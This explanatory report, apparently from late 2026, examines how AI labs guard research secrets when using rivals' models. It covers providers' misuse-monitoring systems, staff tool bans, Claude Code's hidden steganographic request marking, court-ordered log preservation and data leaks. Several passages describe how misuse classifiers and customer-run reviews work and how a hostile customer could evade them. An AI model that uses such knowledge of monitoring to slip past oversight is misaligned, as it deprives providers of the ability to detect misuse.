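The model answers the prompt as usual, and a classifier checks the exchange. The system then discards most exchanges. If the classifier refers one for further checking, or OpenAI's software samples it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and saves them to the customer's account with Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index with the record's location but no copy of the text.

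Later, OpenAI's software can compare related exchanges, presumably by fetching them through the index. When customer-managed keys are on, the software cannot unlock a record with OpenAI's key alone. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer who disagrees can show OpenAI the conversation.

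The researcher's session would probably leave no record unless the software sampled it, in which case an encrypted copy would go to the lab's own storage. OpenAI's staff would not receive the training script or the unpublished fix.

The alerts themselves could still reveal what a rival lab is working on. If the lab normally sets off one hacking alert a week and then sets off 400 in two days, OpenAI could guess that the lab is testing a new model's hacking ability. The lab could avoid this by running such evaluations on its own models.

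The limits on ordinary ZDR still apply, so file uploads, bulk processing and the evaluation tool remain excluded. Private Retention is even narrower and covers only three of OpenAI's interfaces for text requests. In August, OpenAI said it was developing a version that would store the records on OpenAI's machines, with keys that only the customer controls. This would protect the text from OpenAI's staff as long as they could not get the keys, but the customer would have less control over the stored records.

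### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system appears to keep a much fuller record. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, and automated systems check a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen passwords. Once the data has moved to the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.

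When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the case from the cloud account or through an API. The team then reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, keeps its logs in an environment it manages, and Anthropic runs the detection. The bank's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, praised this division of work in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

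Customers have to turn on three protections separately: storage in their own account, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. A lab that turned on only the storage option would be seriously mistaken to assume that this also ruled out human review by Anthropic.

With all three on, the researcher's script and fix would go into the lab's own cloud account, and no Anthropic employee could read them there. The account would also be a new security risk for the lab. In the earlier example, it would hold around 120,000 sessions, and anyone who broke in could search a month of the lab's questions for ideas and passwords.

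Choosing a cloud company is also awkward for a frontier lab. When customers buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or in a version managed by Google, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. That helps a bank that already trusts Google with its records, but a lab that used Claude through Google to keep its secrets from Anthropic would be giving them to another frontier lab.

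Letting customers investigate themselves also weakens the safety case for monitoring. An honest bank will want to know if one of its agents has been hacking into databases, but a front company run by a hostile state would ignore the same alert and report a false alarm. Anthropic can restrict access to customers it has checked, and its classifiers still inspect each request as it arrives. But the system probably works best against stolen accounts, dishonest employees and misbehaving agents, and less well when the customer is the attacker.

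### The terms in force in December 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is still the default for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened as a public beta on 23 November for eligible customers on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

In the meantime, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this exception as a temporary step towards the new safeguards. Anthropic reserves the right to change or withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse, and can add future models to the 30-day rule. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, businesses that filled in the request form for the safeguards were not guaranteed to get them.

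OpenAI customers need the company's approval for zero data retention (ZDR), and the company is releasing its private processing system in phases. These controls don't apply to personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid.

A frontier lab may not qualify for either company's strongest protections, because each company would be deciding whether to approve a direct competitor. The lab would also have trouble justifying the use of Claude to debug a training run, since Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models.

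### What a customer can check

A lab that controls the storage can check that the records are there, that they are encrypted and that they expire on time. It can use its cloud account's logs to see which software opened a record and when. If it also controls the keys, it can withdraw permission and check that the provider's software no longer works on the stored data. Before the data is stored, it can monitor its own network to see what a coding agent sends.

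A customer cannot use the logs in its own account to prove that the provider kept no other copy. Each prompt passes through the provider's machines before any record reaches the customer's storage, and a copy made on those machines would leave no trace in the customer's account. The customer also has to trust that the monitoring software looks only for misuse, and that any signal it sends the provider contains only a category and severity. Promises about training, human access and deletion also rest on contracts, the provider's internal records and whatever audits the provider allows.

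When OpenAI previewed its system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not yet check the central claim that the software finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations. OpenAI's API terms now refer to a technical white paper. That should help security experts find weaknesses in the design, but they would need access to the running system to confirm that it matches the paper. As of early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Gogia considers the approach perfectly feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it.

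Technical checks could replace some of that trust. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Remote attestation lets the hardware send the customer a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The customer's system releases the key only if the fingerprint matches a version that independent experts have inspected. If someone has added code that copies prompts elsewhere, the fingerprint changes and the system withholds the key.

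Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such tools give stronger guarantees than policies alone. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a talk by Tetali, also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each new software version has a different fingerprint, so someone has to inspect it before customers can trust it, but a provider that needs to fix a dangerous flaw within an hour can't wait for a long review. Tetali calls this an open area of exploration, so a lab shouldn't assume that a ZDR contract includes these protections.

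Even a perfect attestation system would have to decrypt the researcher's prompt for the model to process it, and in the systems on sale the provider's classifiers process it too. A promise that employees cannot see the text is therefore weaker than a promise that the provider's systems cannot access it, and neither company promises the latter.

The provider also keeps metadata, which can include more than usage and billing records. Under OpenAI's terms for storing data in a chosen region, metadata also includes the structured output schema, a template for the fields a program wants in each answer, and the protections for customer content don't cover it. If a lab's evaluation schema has fields called "hid_its_goal" and "helped_with_pathogen", anyone who reads it can tell what the lab is testing without seeing the questions or answers.

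## Which outside AI tools AI developers let their own staff use

An AI developer has more to lose than a bank when its staff use a rival's AI, but it can also offer them an in-house tool. The known rules vary widely. Google reportedly lets all its engineers use Claude, while Alibaba has told its staff to uninstall it. Most of these rules don't seem to be mainly intended to keep research secret.

| Company | Who and what the rule covers | Main reason reported | Enforcement reported |
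|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, June 2026 | Engineers in the applied AI engineering division, who face strict limits on Claude Code and Codex | Keeping rivals' outputs out of Meta's training data | A pause on some tasks, and human review |
| Alibaba, from 10 July 2026 | All employees, who may not use Claude Code or, reportedly, any other Anthropic product | Hidden code in Claude Code | An order to uninstall the products |
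| Amazon, until spring 2026 | Engineers, who needed approval to use outside coding tools on live products | Improving Amazon's own coding tool, Kiro | A formal approval process |
| Google, reported September 2026 | All engineers, who may use Claude | Not given | Not given |

### Meta's limits on Claude Code and Codex

In June 2026, The Information described internal guidelines that strictly limit how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division use Claude Code and Codex. One memo told teams to pause some tasks involving these tools because the outputs might get into Meta's training data. It warned that this could cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

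Meta's engineers may not use AI outputs to create test tasks or analyse code, and people must still review the work, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*. Meta said only that it has clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools.

Meta is building a coding agent, MetaCode, to replace the outside tools its engineers rely on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing systems. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) points out that Meta could break these terms by accident and be sued. Meta still wants its engineers to use the outside tools, but more carefully.

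Cost also gives Meta a reason to rely less on outside AI tools and to finish MetaCode quickly. The Decoder reports that the company was on track to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026. Cost doesn't explain the pause, though, which the memo linked to training data.

### Distillation by accident

Distillation usually means collecting a rival's answers on purpose, but Meta's engineers could do it by accident. Suppose an engineer uses Claude Code to fix a bug in a photo-sorting program, checks the fix and adds it to Meta's code. A year later, another team uses that code to train MetaCode. Claude's fix is then helping to train a competing model, and the engineer and the other team may not realise it. Human review doesn't solve this, because Claude still wrote the fix.

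Test tasks could have a larger effect than bug fixes if Meta uses them for training. In reinforcement learning, a task's tests determine which of MetaCode's attempts training favours, so if Claude wrote the tests, they define what counts as a good solution. A single task could influence a thousand attempts, whereas a bug fix is one example.

Meta has since asked for more code from its staff to improve its models. Mann, in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that Maher Saba, a vice president in the applied AI division, asked engineers across the company to write at least one code change a week for this purpose. If 5,000 engineers did so, and one change in ten contained code from Claude, Meta would collect:

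5,000 × 0.1 × 52 = 26,000 such changes a year.

That is a small fraction of the 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, so Meta would probably gain little of Claude's ability this way. The greater risk is to Meta's relations with Anthropic and OpenAI, because Meta could break their terms with far fewer examples than it would need to copy a model.

The examples might also be unusually useful. An engineer who gets a poor answer from MetaCode may be tempted to fix it with Claude Code, and the correction is exactly what MetaCode needs to learn. In May, The Pragmatic Engineer reported that Meta had assigned 20–40% of the engineers in several teams to label data, and a bored engineer might well ask Claude to do that too.

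Cleaning up afterwards is difficult because code rarely shows which tool wrote it, and labels can be wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer noted that Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had credited Copilot as a co-author for code it had not helped write.

A rival might notice the problem from the finished model's behaviour. Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that one of Alibaba's Qwen models often seemed to imitate Claude and sometimes identified itself as Claude (Washington Post, cited in Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*). This is suggestive, but a model could also pick up such habits from Claude's answers on public web pages.

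### What Meta's engineers send out

Meta's memo concerned what comes into the company. The Decoder's and The Next Web's summaries of the documents don't mention a limit on what engineers may send to Anthropic or OpenAI. Given its size, Meta probably has separate rules about that.

A rule against accidental distillation can miss the most revealing prompts. If an engineer asks Claude Code for 500 practice problems about sorting lists, Anthropic learns very little, but Claude's output may end up in MetaCode's training data. If the engineer instead asks why a training run slows down on more than 10,000 chips, Anthropic learns about the size of the run and a problem with it. Meta can use that answer without putting it in the training data.

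Meta's restriction on code analysis might prevent the second request, and teams that paused their work presumably sent less to the providers. But these are side effects of a rule with a different purpose. To protect its research, Meta would need to decide which projects an outside agent may open, regardless of what happens to the agent's answers.

### Alibaba's ban and the hidden code

Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code for work from 10 July 2026. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) cites an insider who confirmed that staff also had to uninstall Anthropic's models and other agents and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding assistant. In a notice quoted by the South China Morning Post, the company put Claude Code on a "list of high-risk software with security vulnerabilities". The evidence for the wider ban on Anthropic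 products comes from insiders' accounts.

Four months earlier, Alibaba had been encouraging staff to use AI tools. It reimbursed them for outside development tools as well as its own, according to a Chinese media report cited in CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI business under new group* (2026). The report doesn't say whether any staff were reimbursed for Claude.

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the hidden code on 30 June. Thereallo, a web developer who had been inspecting Claude Code for privacy problems, published the relevant parts in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026).

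The code ran only if Claude Code was sending its requests through an address other than Anthropic's own. Developers in China often use such an address to reach Claude through a reseller, but a company might also set one up to monitor its employees' traffic. The code then checked three things:

- whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi
- whether the address belonged to a long list of domains, which included Chinese companies and resellers
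- whether the address contained a keyword linked to a Chinese AI lab, such as "deepseek" or "moonshot".

Claude Code hid the answers in a sentence that gives the model today's date. A Chinese time zone changed the dashes in the date to slashes. The other two checks determined which of four nearly identical apostrophes appeared in the word "Today's". Together these gave:

2 date formats × 4 apostrophes = 8 combinations.

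That is enough for three yes-or-no answers. Anthropic probably put the signal in the text of the prompt because a proxy can hide the user's network address from Anthropic but normally passes that text on.

Alibaba's domain, alibaba-inc.com, was on the list. If Alibaba had run a gateway there to check its engineers' prompts for secrets, the gateway would have helped Anthropic, a rival, flag those engineers. The hidden code would have shown Anthropic that the requests came through a listed address, though not which one.

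The three answers contained no source code or research, and the users were already sending Anthropic their prompts. The same part of the program could also put the user's email address into the prompt, and a company address would identify an employer much more clearly than an apostrophe would.

Alibaba's warning of back-door risks overstates what the researchers found. A back door is normally a hidden way to get into or control a system, and the published code only labelled requests. Thereallo called the labelling "not a malicious feature" but a strange choice for a tool that users are asked to trust. Claude Code can read files and run commands, so customers have good reason to worry about anything its developer hides in it.

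Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed the feature on X, calling it "an experiment we launched in March" to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes him as saying that the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the feature. According to LegitMichel777, it first appeared in a version released on 2 April, and the release notes didn't mention it. Anthropic approved the feature's removal on 1 July. By 7 July, the company had not published a detailed explanation, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026).

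Anthropic had agreed to remove the code before Alibaba's ban took effect. If the code had been Alibaba's only concern, it could have required staff to install the new version, but an update doesn't restore trust in a company that hid a feature for three months. In The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said it was unsurprising that large Chinese companies wouldn't want staff using a tool that could detect them.

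Alibaba had other reasons to ban Claude Code. On 10 June, Anthropic had written to leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee accusing operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of distilling Claude. Anthropic alleged that they used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*. Alibaba has denied wrongdoing.

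Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese-owned companies to use Claude, even through foreign subsidiaries, so any Alibaba engineer who used it was probably breaking Anthropic's rules. A source told Reuters that this could expose Alibaba to legal and compliance risks. A ban reduces those risks whether or not the software is dangerous, and it also gives Qoder more users.

Whatever its motive, Alibaba's ban keeps research from Anthropic more effectively than Meta's rules do, because it applies to all employees regardless of how they use the answers. Reports of the ban mention only Anthropic's products, so it's unclear whether Alibaba staff may send the same work to OpenAI.

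### Amazon's reversal

Amazon makes its own models and has invested heavily in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2025 it changed its internal guidance on Codex to "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The following month, two senior vice presidents told staff in a memo that Kiro was now Amazon's recommended AI development tool and asked them to help improve it.

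Amazon engineers could not use outside coding tools for production code unless their team went through a formal approval process. In one internal discussion, about 1,500 employees supported a call to adopt Claude Code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Some complained that they had to sell Claude Code to customers through Amazon Bedrock but could not use it themselves.

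Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* adds that Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon's engineers could therefore still use Claude, but the restriction steered them towards Amazon's version of the software that surrounds the model and assembles its prompts.

The software staff use to reach a model still matters for secrecy because it can affect which company receives their prompts. If Kiro reaches Claude through Bedrock, as seems likely, Amazon can keep the prompts within its own cloud, whereas an engineer who opens Claude Code with a personal Anthropic account sends prompts to Anthropic. A rule that names only the model would not distinguish between these cases.

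By early May 2026, Amazon had lifted its ban and allowed both Claude Code and Codex. The Pragmatic Engineer says the ban was an attempt to improve Kiro. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* attributes the change to growing demand from employees. Neither explanation suggests that Amazon had decided its code was no longer sensitive, or that Anthropic and OpenAI had become safer places to send it.

### Google and the rules for researchers

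There is much less evidence about Google. 观察者网's *英伟达限制员工使用Claude* (2026), an article about Nvidia's restrictions, says in one sentence that Google, by contrast, allows all its engineers to use Claude. It gives no reason and doesn't specify which accounts or data the permission covers.

Google may be taking less risk than it seems, because it can run Claude in its own cloud and keep the data there. If its engineers use Claude that way, Anthropic should see much less of their work than if they used ordinary Claude accounts. A smaller lab without a cloud business can't arrange this for itself.

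"All engineers" may not include every researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab. A company could sensibly let a product engineer use Claude to fix a calendar app but forbid a researcher from using it to improve the training method for the next Gemini model.

The accounts of the other companies' rules don't make this distinction clearly either. Meta's guidelines come closest because they apply to a division that works on AI, but "applied AI engineering" isn't the same as fundamental research. Alibaba's ban covers all staff, including researchers. Amazon's approval process depended on whether the code was for a live product, so an unpublished experiment might have faced fewer restrictions than code for a shopping page, even if the experiment was more valuable to a rival.

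The earlier disputes with Anthropic show what some OpenAI and xAI staff did, but not what their employers allowed. xAI's management evidently knew that engineers used Claude, since co-founder Tony Wu wrote to his team about losing access to it. This suggests xAI tolerated the practice, but not that it let staff send it everything they worked on. The distillation accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are also poor evidence of those labs' rules on using outside AI for routine work such as fixing a bug.

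### What a ban costs

The strongest argument for letting staff use outside tools is that a competitor may make the best one. Wu expected losing Claude to slow xAI's engineers, and Meta still relies on Claude Code and Codex while it builds a replacement. Apple, which restricted Copilot in 2023, has accidentally revealed that it uses Claude Code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

None of this evidence shows how much a company loses by banning an outside tool. The 1,500 Amazon employees who backed Claude Code show that many engineers wanted it, but people who were happy with Kiro had little reason to join the discussion. Amazon says about 70% of its software engineers used Kiro, but it had told them to, so the figure doesn't show that Kiro was as good as Claude Code.

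The cost of a ban depends on the gap between the forbidden tool and the best one that staff may still use. Suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers who work 40 hours a week. A rival's agent saves each of them ten hours, and the lab's own agent saves eight. If the lab bans the rival's agent, it loses:

1,000 × 2 = 2,000 hours a week, or the work of 50 engineers.

If it had no agent of its own, it would lose the work of 250. This may be why bans appeal more to companies that already have a fairly good tool, and why Amazon's engineers objected to a ban that left them with the same underlying model.

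The company may recover some of that loss, because engineers who have to use its own tool find faults, and their corrections can help improve it. Amazon asked for that help in its memo, and Meta is asking for much the same with MetaCode. But the loss continues for as long as the tool stays behind its competitors, and Amazon gave up after about six months.

Staff also learn about a rival by using its product. An engineer who spends a month with Claude Code will learn where it fails and which features are worth copying, which a benchmark score may not show. But a small team could do much of this on public code, so a lab can study its competitors without letting all its staff send them private work.

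Bans can also make staff use of outside tools harder to monitor. Some xAI engineers reportedly turned to personal accounts and an intermediary after Anthropic cut them off. In China, resellers offer Claude subscriptions that normally cost $100 a month for as little as $12, according to Belanger. An Alibaba engineer who ignored the ban and bought one could expose the company's code to both the reseller and Anthropic, and Alibaba would have no contract with either.

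Restrictions make the most sense for the few people who work on a lab's most valuable ideas. If the lab in the example banned the rival's agent for only 50 researchers, it would lose 100 hours of work a week, or the work of two and a half people. One good training method could easily be worth more than that. Nvidia reportedly divides work in a similar way, using Anthropic's Fable for open-source software and its own Nemotron models for sensitive projects.

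A narrow ban requires the lab to separate its files as well as its staff. If the secret training code is in the same repository as the calendar app, an engineer allowed to use Claude Code on the app may send both to Anthropic. The lab would have to put the secret code somewhere the outside agent can't access, and keep the 50 researchers from moving it back when they want its help.

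## Court orders, breaches and public links that expose stored conversations

An AI provider can lose control of what customers send it even if it keeps all its promises. A court can order it to save or hand over conversations, users can publish them by mistake, and attackers can break into the provider or a tool connected to it. Using an outside AI service can also weaken a secret's legal protection, which matters if a lab later wants to sue someone for taking it.

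### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other news outlets later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence because some might show the chatbot reproducing their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

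OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, as it had told its users, but the order overrode that policy. The company asked Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, to reconsider. He refused in June, reasoning that some users might delete chats because they had been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of conversations. The two orders covered different accounts, as OpenAI explained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

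| Account | Order to keep deleted data (2025) | Sample of 20 million chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT Team, since renamed Business | Covered | Not covered |
| API without zero data retention (ZDR) | Covered | Not covered |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Not covered | Not covered |
| API with ZDR | Not covered | Not covered |

If a lab had bought ChatGPT Team, a business account, OpenAI would still have had to keep the chats that the lab's staff deleted. Only Enterprise, Edu or zero data retention (ZDR) would have prevented that. With ZDR, OpenAI had no stored chats to preserve.

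OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI said later in October that it was storing data from April to September 2025 and only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. So if a researcher in California pasted a training script into a personal account in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same day, OpenAI probably still had a copy months later.

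The agreement contains another exception. OpenAI had searched for accounts associated with about 90 web domains chosen by the plaintiffs, most of them news sites, and agreed to keep preserving those accounts' data. If someone suing a provider listed a lab's email domain, the provider could use the same method to find staff accounts registered under that domain and stop deleting their conversations.

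### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The plaintiffs first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so it did not include the deleted material OpenAI had been ordered to keep.

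OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. The plaintiffs wanted all of it, and Wang agreed with them in November 2025. In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited the plaintiffs' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations bore directly on their articles. That comes to:

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200 conversations, and 20,000,000 × 0.00006 = 1,200.

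Nearly all of the other conversations belonged to people with no connection to the case, who had no chance to object. Wang still considered them relevant because OpenAI's defence depends partly on how people use ChatGPT for other things. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied.

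OpenAI removed names, contact details and similar identifiers first. It said it would also scrub passwords, which would protect some security details. But it told the court under oath that its process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as "confidential source code" and "proprietary trading strategies". An algorithmic insight belongs in the same category.

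De-identification can also fail to hide who a user is. As OpenAI reminded the court, AOL released the searches of 650,000 unnamed users in 2006, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. The code name of an unreleased model could identify a lab just as easily.

A lab can roughly estimate its own exposure. OpenAI had tens of billions of logs to sample from. Suppose there were 20 billion, and a lab's staff had 50,000 conversations on personal accounts during those two years. The lab should expect the sample to contain about:

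50,000 × (20 million ÷ 20 billion) = 50 of them.

Most would probably be about holidays or recipes, but a few might contain code.

Only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their hired technical consultants can see the sample. A court order forbids them to publish it, and OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop them copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant. The consultants are the most likely to recognise a useful training method, but they would first have to come across it among 20 million conversations. No public evidence suggests that anyone has found or used a company's secret this way.

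In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to de-identify them, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the 88 million conversations had been discovered only recently. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

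In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked for sanctions against OpenAI, and a lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its training data and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI had told the court that it compresses old conversations and can't search their text without decompressing them. The accusation comes from an opponent in a lawsuit, but how well OpenAI can search its records also matters to anyone who suspects a leak. Buckmaster and Thom, the mathematicians who asked whether OpenAI had trained on their work, would need this kind of search.

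Other providers face the same demands. Anthropic agreed to hand over a sample of five million records in a copyright case brought by music publishers. OpenAI stresses that Anthropic did so willingly, but Wang and the Times both cited that agreement as a reason for OpenAI to do the same.

Any business account would have kept a lab out of the 20 million chats, but that was a result of this particular dispute, not a general rule. If one AI company sued another for stealing its research, business accounts would be the obvious place to look. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models also creates records that a court could order preserved, which wouldn't exist under zero data retention. If the records sit in the customer's own cloud storage instead, a court may have to ask the customer for them, which would at least give the customer a chance to object.

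### Shared chats that turned up in Google

In July 2025, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had created a link to share each chat and ticked a box that let search engines find it. Many apparently hadn't understood what the box did. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" that had made it too easy to share things by accident.

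OpenAI also worked with search engines to take the pages down, but it could not recall copies people had already made. The news site 404 Media reported a few days later that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the shared conversations.

In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Pressing the share button created a web page that search engines could find, and users got no warning or choice about this. Some pages included files that users had uploaded, and at least one conversation contained a password.

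One of the people affected was Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who later criticised the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. He had used Grok to summarise his own blog posts and shared the result with his team, so no secrets leaked. But he had thought the link was private, and a researcher sharing a long debugging session with a colleague could easily make the same mistake.

Public links are worse for a secret than the court order, because anyone can read an indexed page, including a rival's staff, and nobody de-identifies it first. However, they expose far fewer conversations, and a lab can search for its own project names to see whether anything has appeared.

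A business account would probably have prevented most of these exposures, because an employer can usually restrict shared links to its own staff or turn them off. Zero data retention (ZDR) would have prevented them too, because a provider can't publish a conversation it hasn't stored. Neither helps when an employee copies an AI's answer into a public forum or uses a personal account.

### The Drift breach

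Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. In August 2025, intruders who had compromised Drift copied data from the customer records of hundreds of companies that used it. One of these companies was the web security company Cloudflare, which published a detailed account of what it lost on 2 September.

Cloudflare had connected Drift to Salesforce, where it kept its customer records. The intruders took the text of its support cases. Customers asking for help often paste in logs, settings and sometimes passwords. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It also told customers to treat anything they had sent through the support system as compromised.

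The stolen material was support messages, not prompts to a model like ChatGPT, so the case doesn't show that intruders have read a frontier lab's conversations with a rival's model. But support messages are a lot like debugging prompts, because in both people hand over technical details to get a problem fixed. Some customers who lost data had probably never heard of Drift, because they had dealt only with Cloudflare.

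Cloudflare's business account didn't protect it. ZDR at Drift wouldn't have helped either, because the stolen text was in Cloudflare's own Salesforce records, which Drift could access. A lab takes a similar risk when it connects an outside coding agent to its bug tracker or internal chat, and the best protection is to limit what the agent can open.

If thieves took a provider's own logs, zero data retention (ZDR) would protect nearly everything it covers, but the thieves could get up to a month of prompts from an ordinary business account.

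### Heppner's documents and what the judge decided

Lawyers often cite *United States v. Heppner* as a warning about secrets and chatbots. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, which included some information from his lawyers. FBI agents searched his home when they arrested him in November 2025, and his lawyers later said the seized material included about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude.

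Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents fell under attorney-client privilege, which lets people keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court. They also invoked the work product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both arguments on 10 February 2026 and explained why a week later in a *Memorandum* (Rakoff, 2026).

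Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the claim of privilege. He also found that the conversations weren't confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose data to third parties, including government authorities. Finally, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, and his lawyers had not told him to use it. For that second reason, the work product claim failed too. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if his lawyers had directed him to use Claude.

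Rakoff applied ordinary principles that don't depend on the technology, according to the law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026). Venable says some commentators overstated the ruling by concluding that using AI automatically gives up privilege. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs with Rakoff's decision, another court protected work that a litigant had prepared with AI.

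Zero data retention would not have affected the search, because the FBI took the documents from Heppner, not from Anthropic. A business account with strict confidentiality terms would have weakened Rakoff's point about the privacy policy, but not his point that Claude isn't a lawyer.

### Why privilege and trade secrets are different

Rakoff's opinion does not mention trade secrets. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. An unpublished training method could easily qualify, but a list of techniques from published papers would not, even if a lab marked it "confidential".

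Sharing information with an outsider is more likely to end privilege than trade secret protection. Courts interpret privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of a case, and a client who shows a lawyer's advice to an outside company will often lose the privilege. Under trade secret law, businesses can share secrets with suppliers if they do so carefully. A chip designer, for example, can send its plans to a factory under a confidentiality agreement and still claim them as trade secrets. Similarly, a lab that sends code to a provider under a strict contract has a much better argument than Heppner had.

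Part of Rakoff's reasoning could still apply to trade secrets. If a consumer privacy policy means that users can't reasonably expect confidentiality, a court might decide that a secret typed into that service was not reasonably protected. Mondaq's *The AI Knows Too Much* makes this argument and calls the implications for trade secrets "direct". That claim goes too far for business accounts, because Rakoff did not consider their terms.

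### The court that ruled on trade secrets directly

A federal court in California had already addressed the question on 5 January 2026, in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, said she had used ChatGPT to develop several "frameworks" for AI systems, along with a companion device called "Soul Shard". She accused OpenAI of turning her ideas into products, including ChatGPT Agent.

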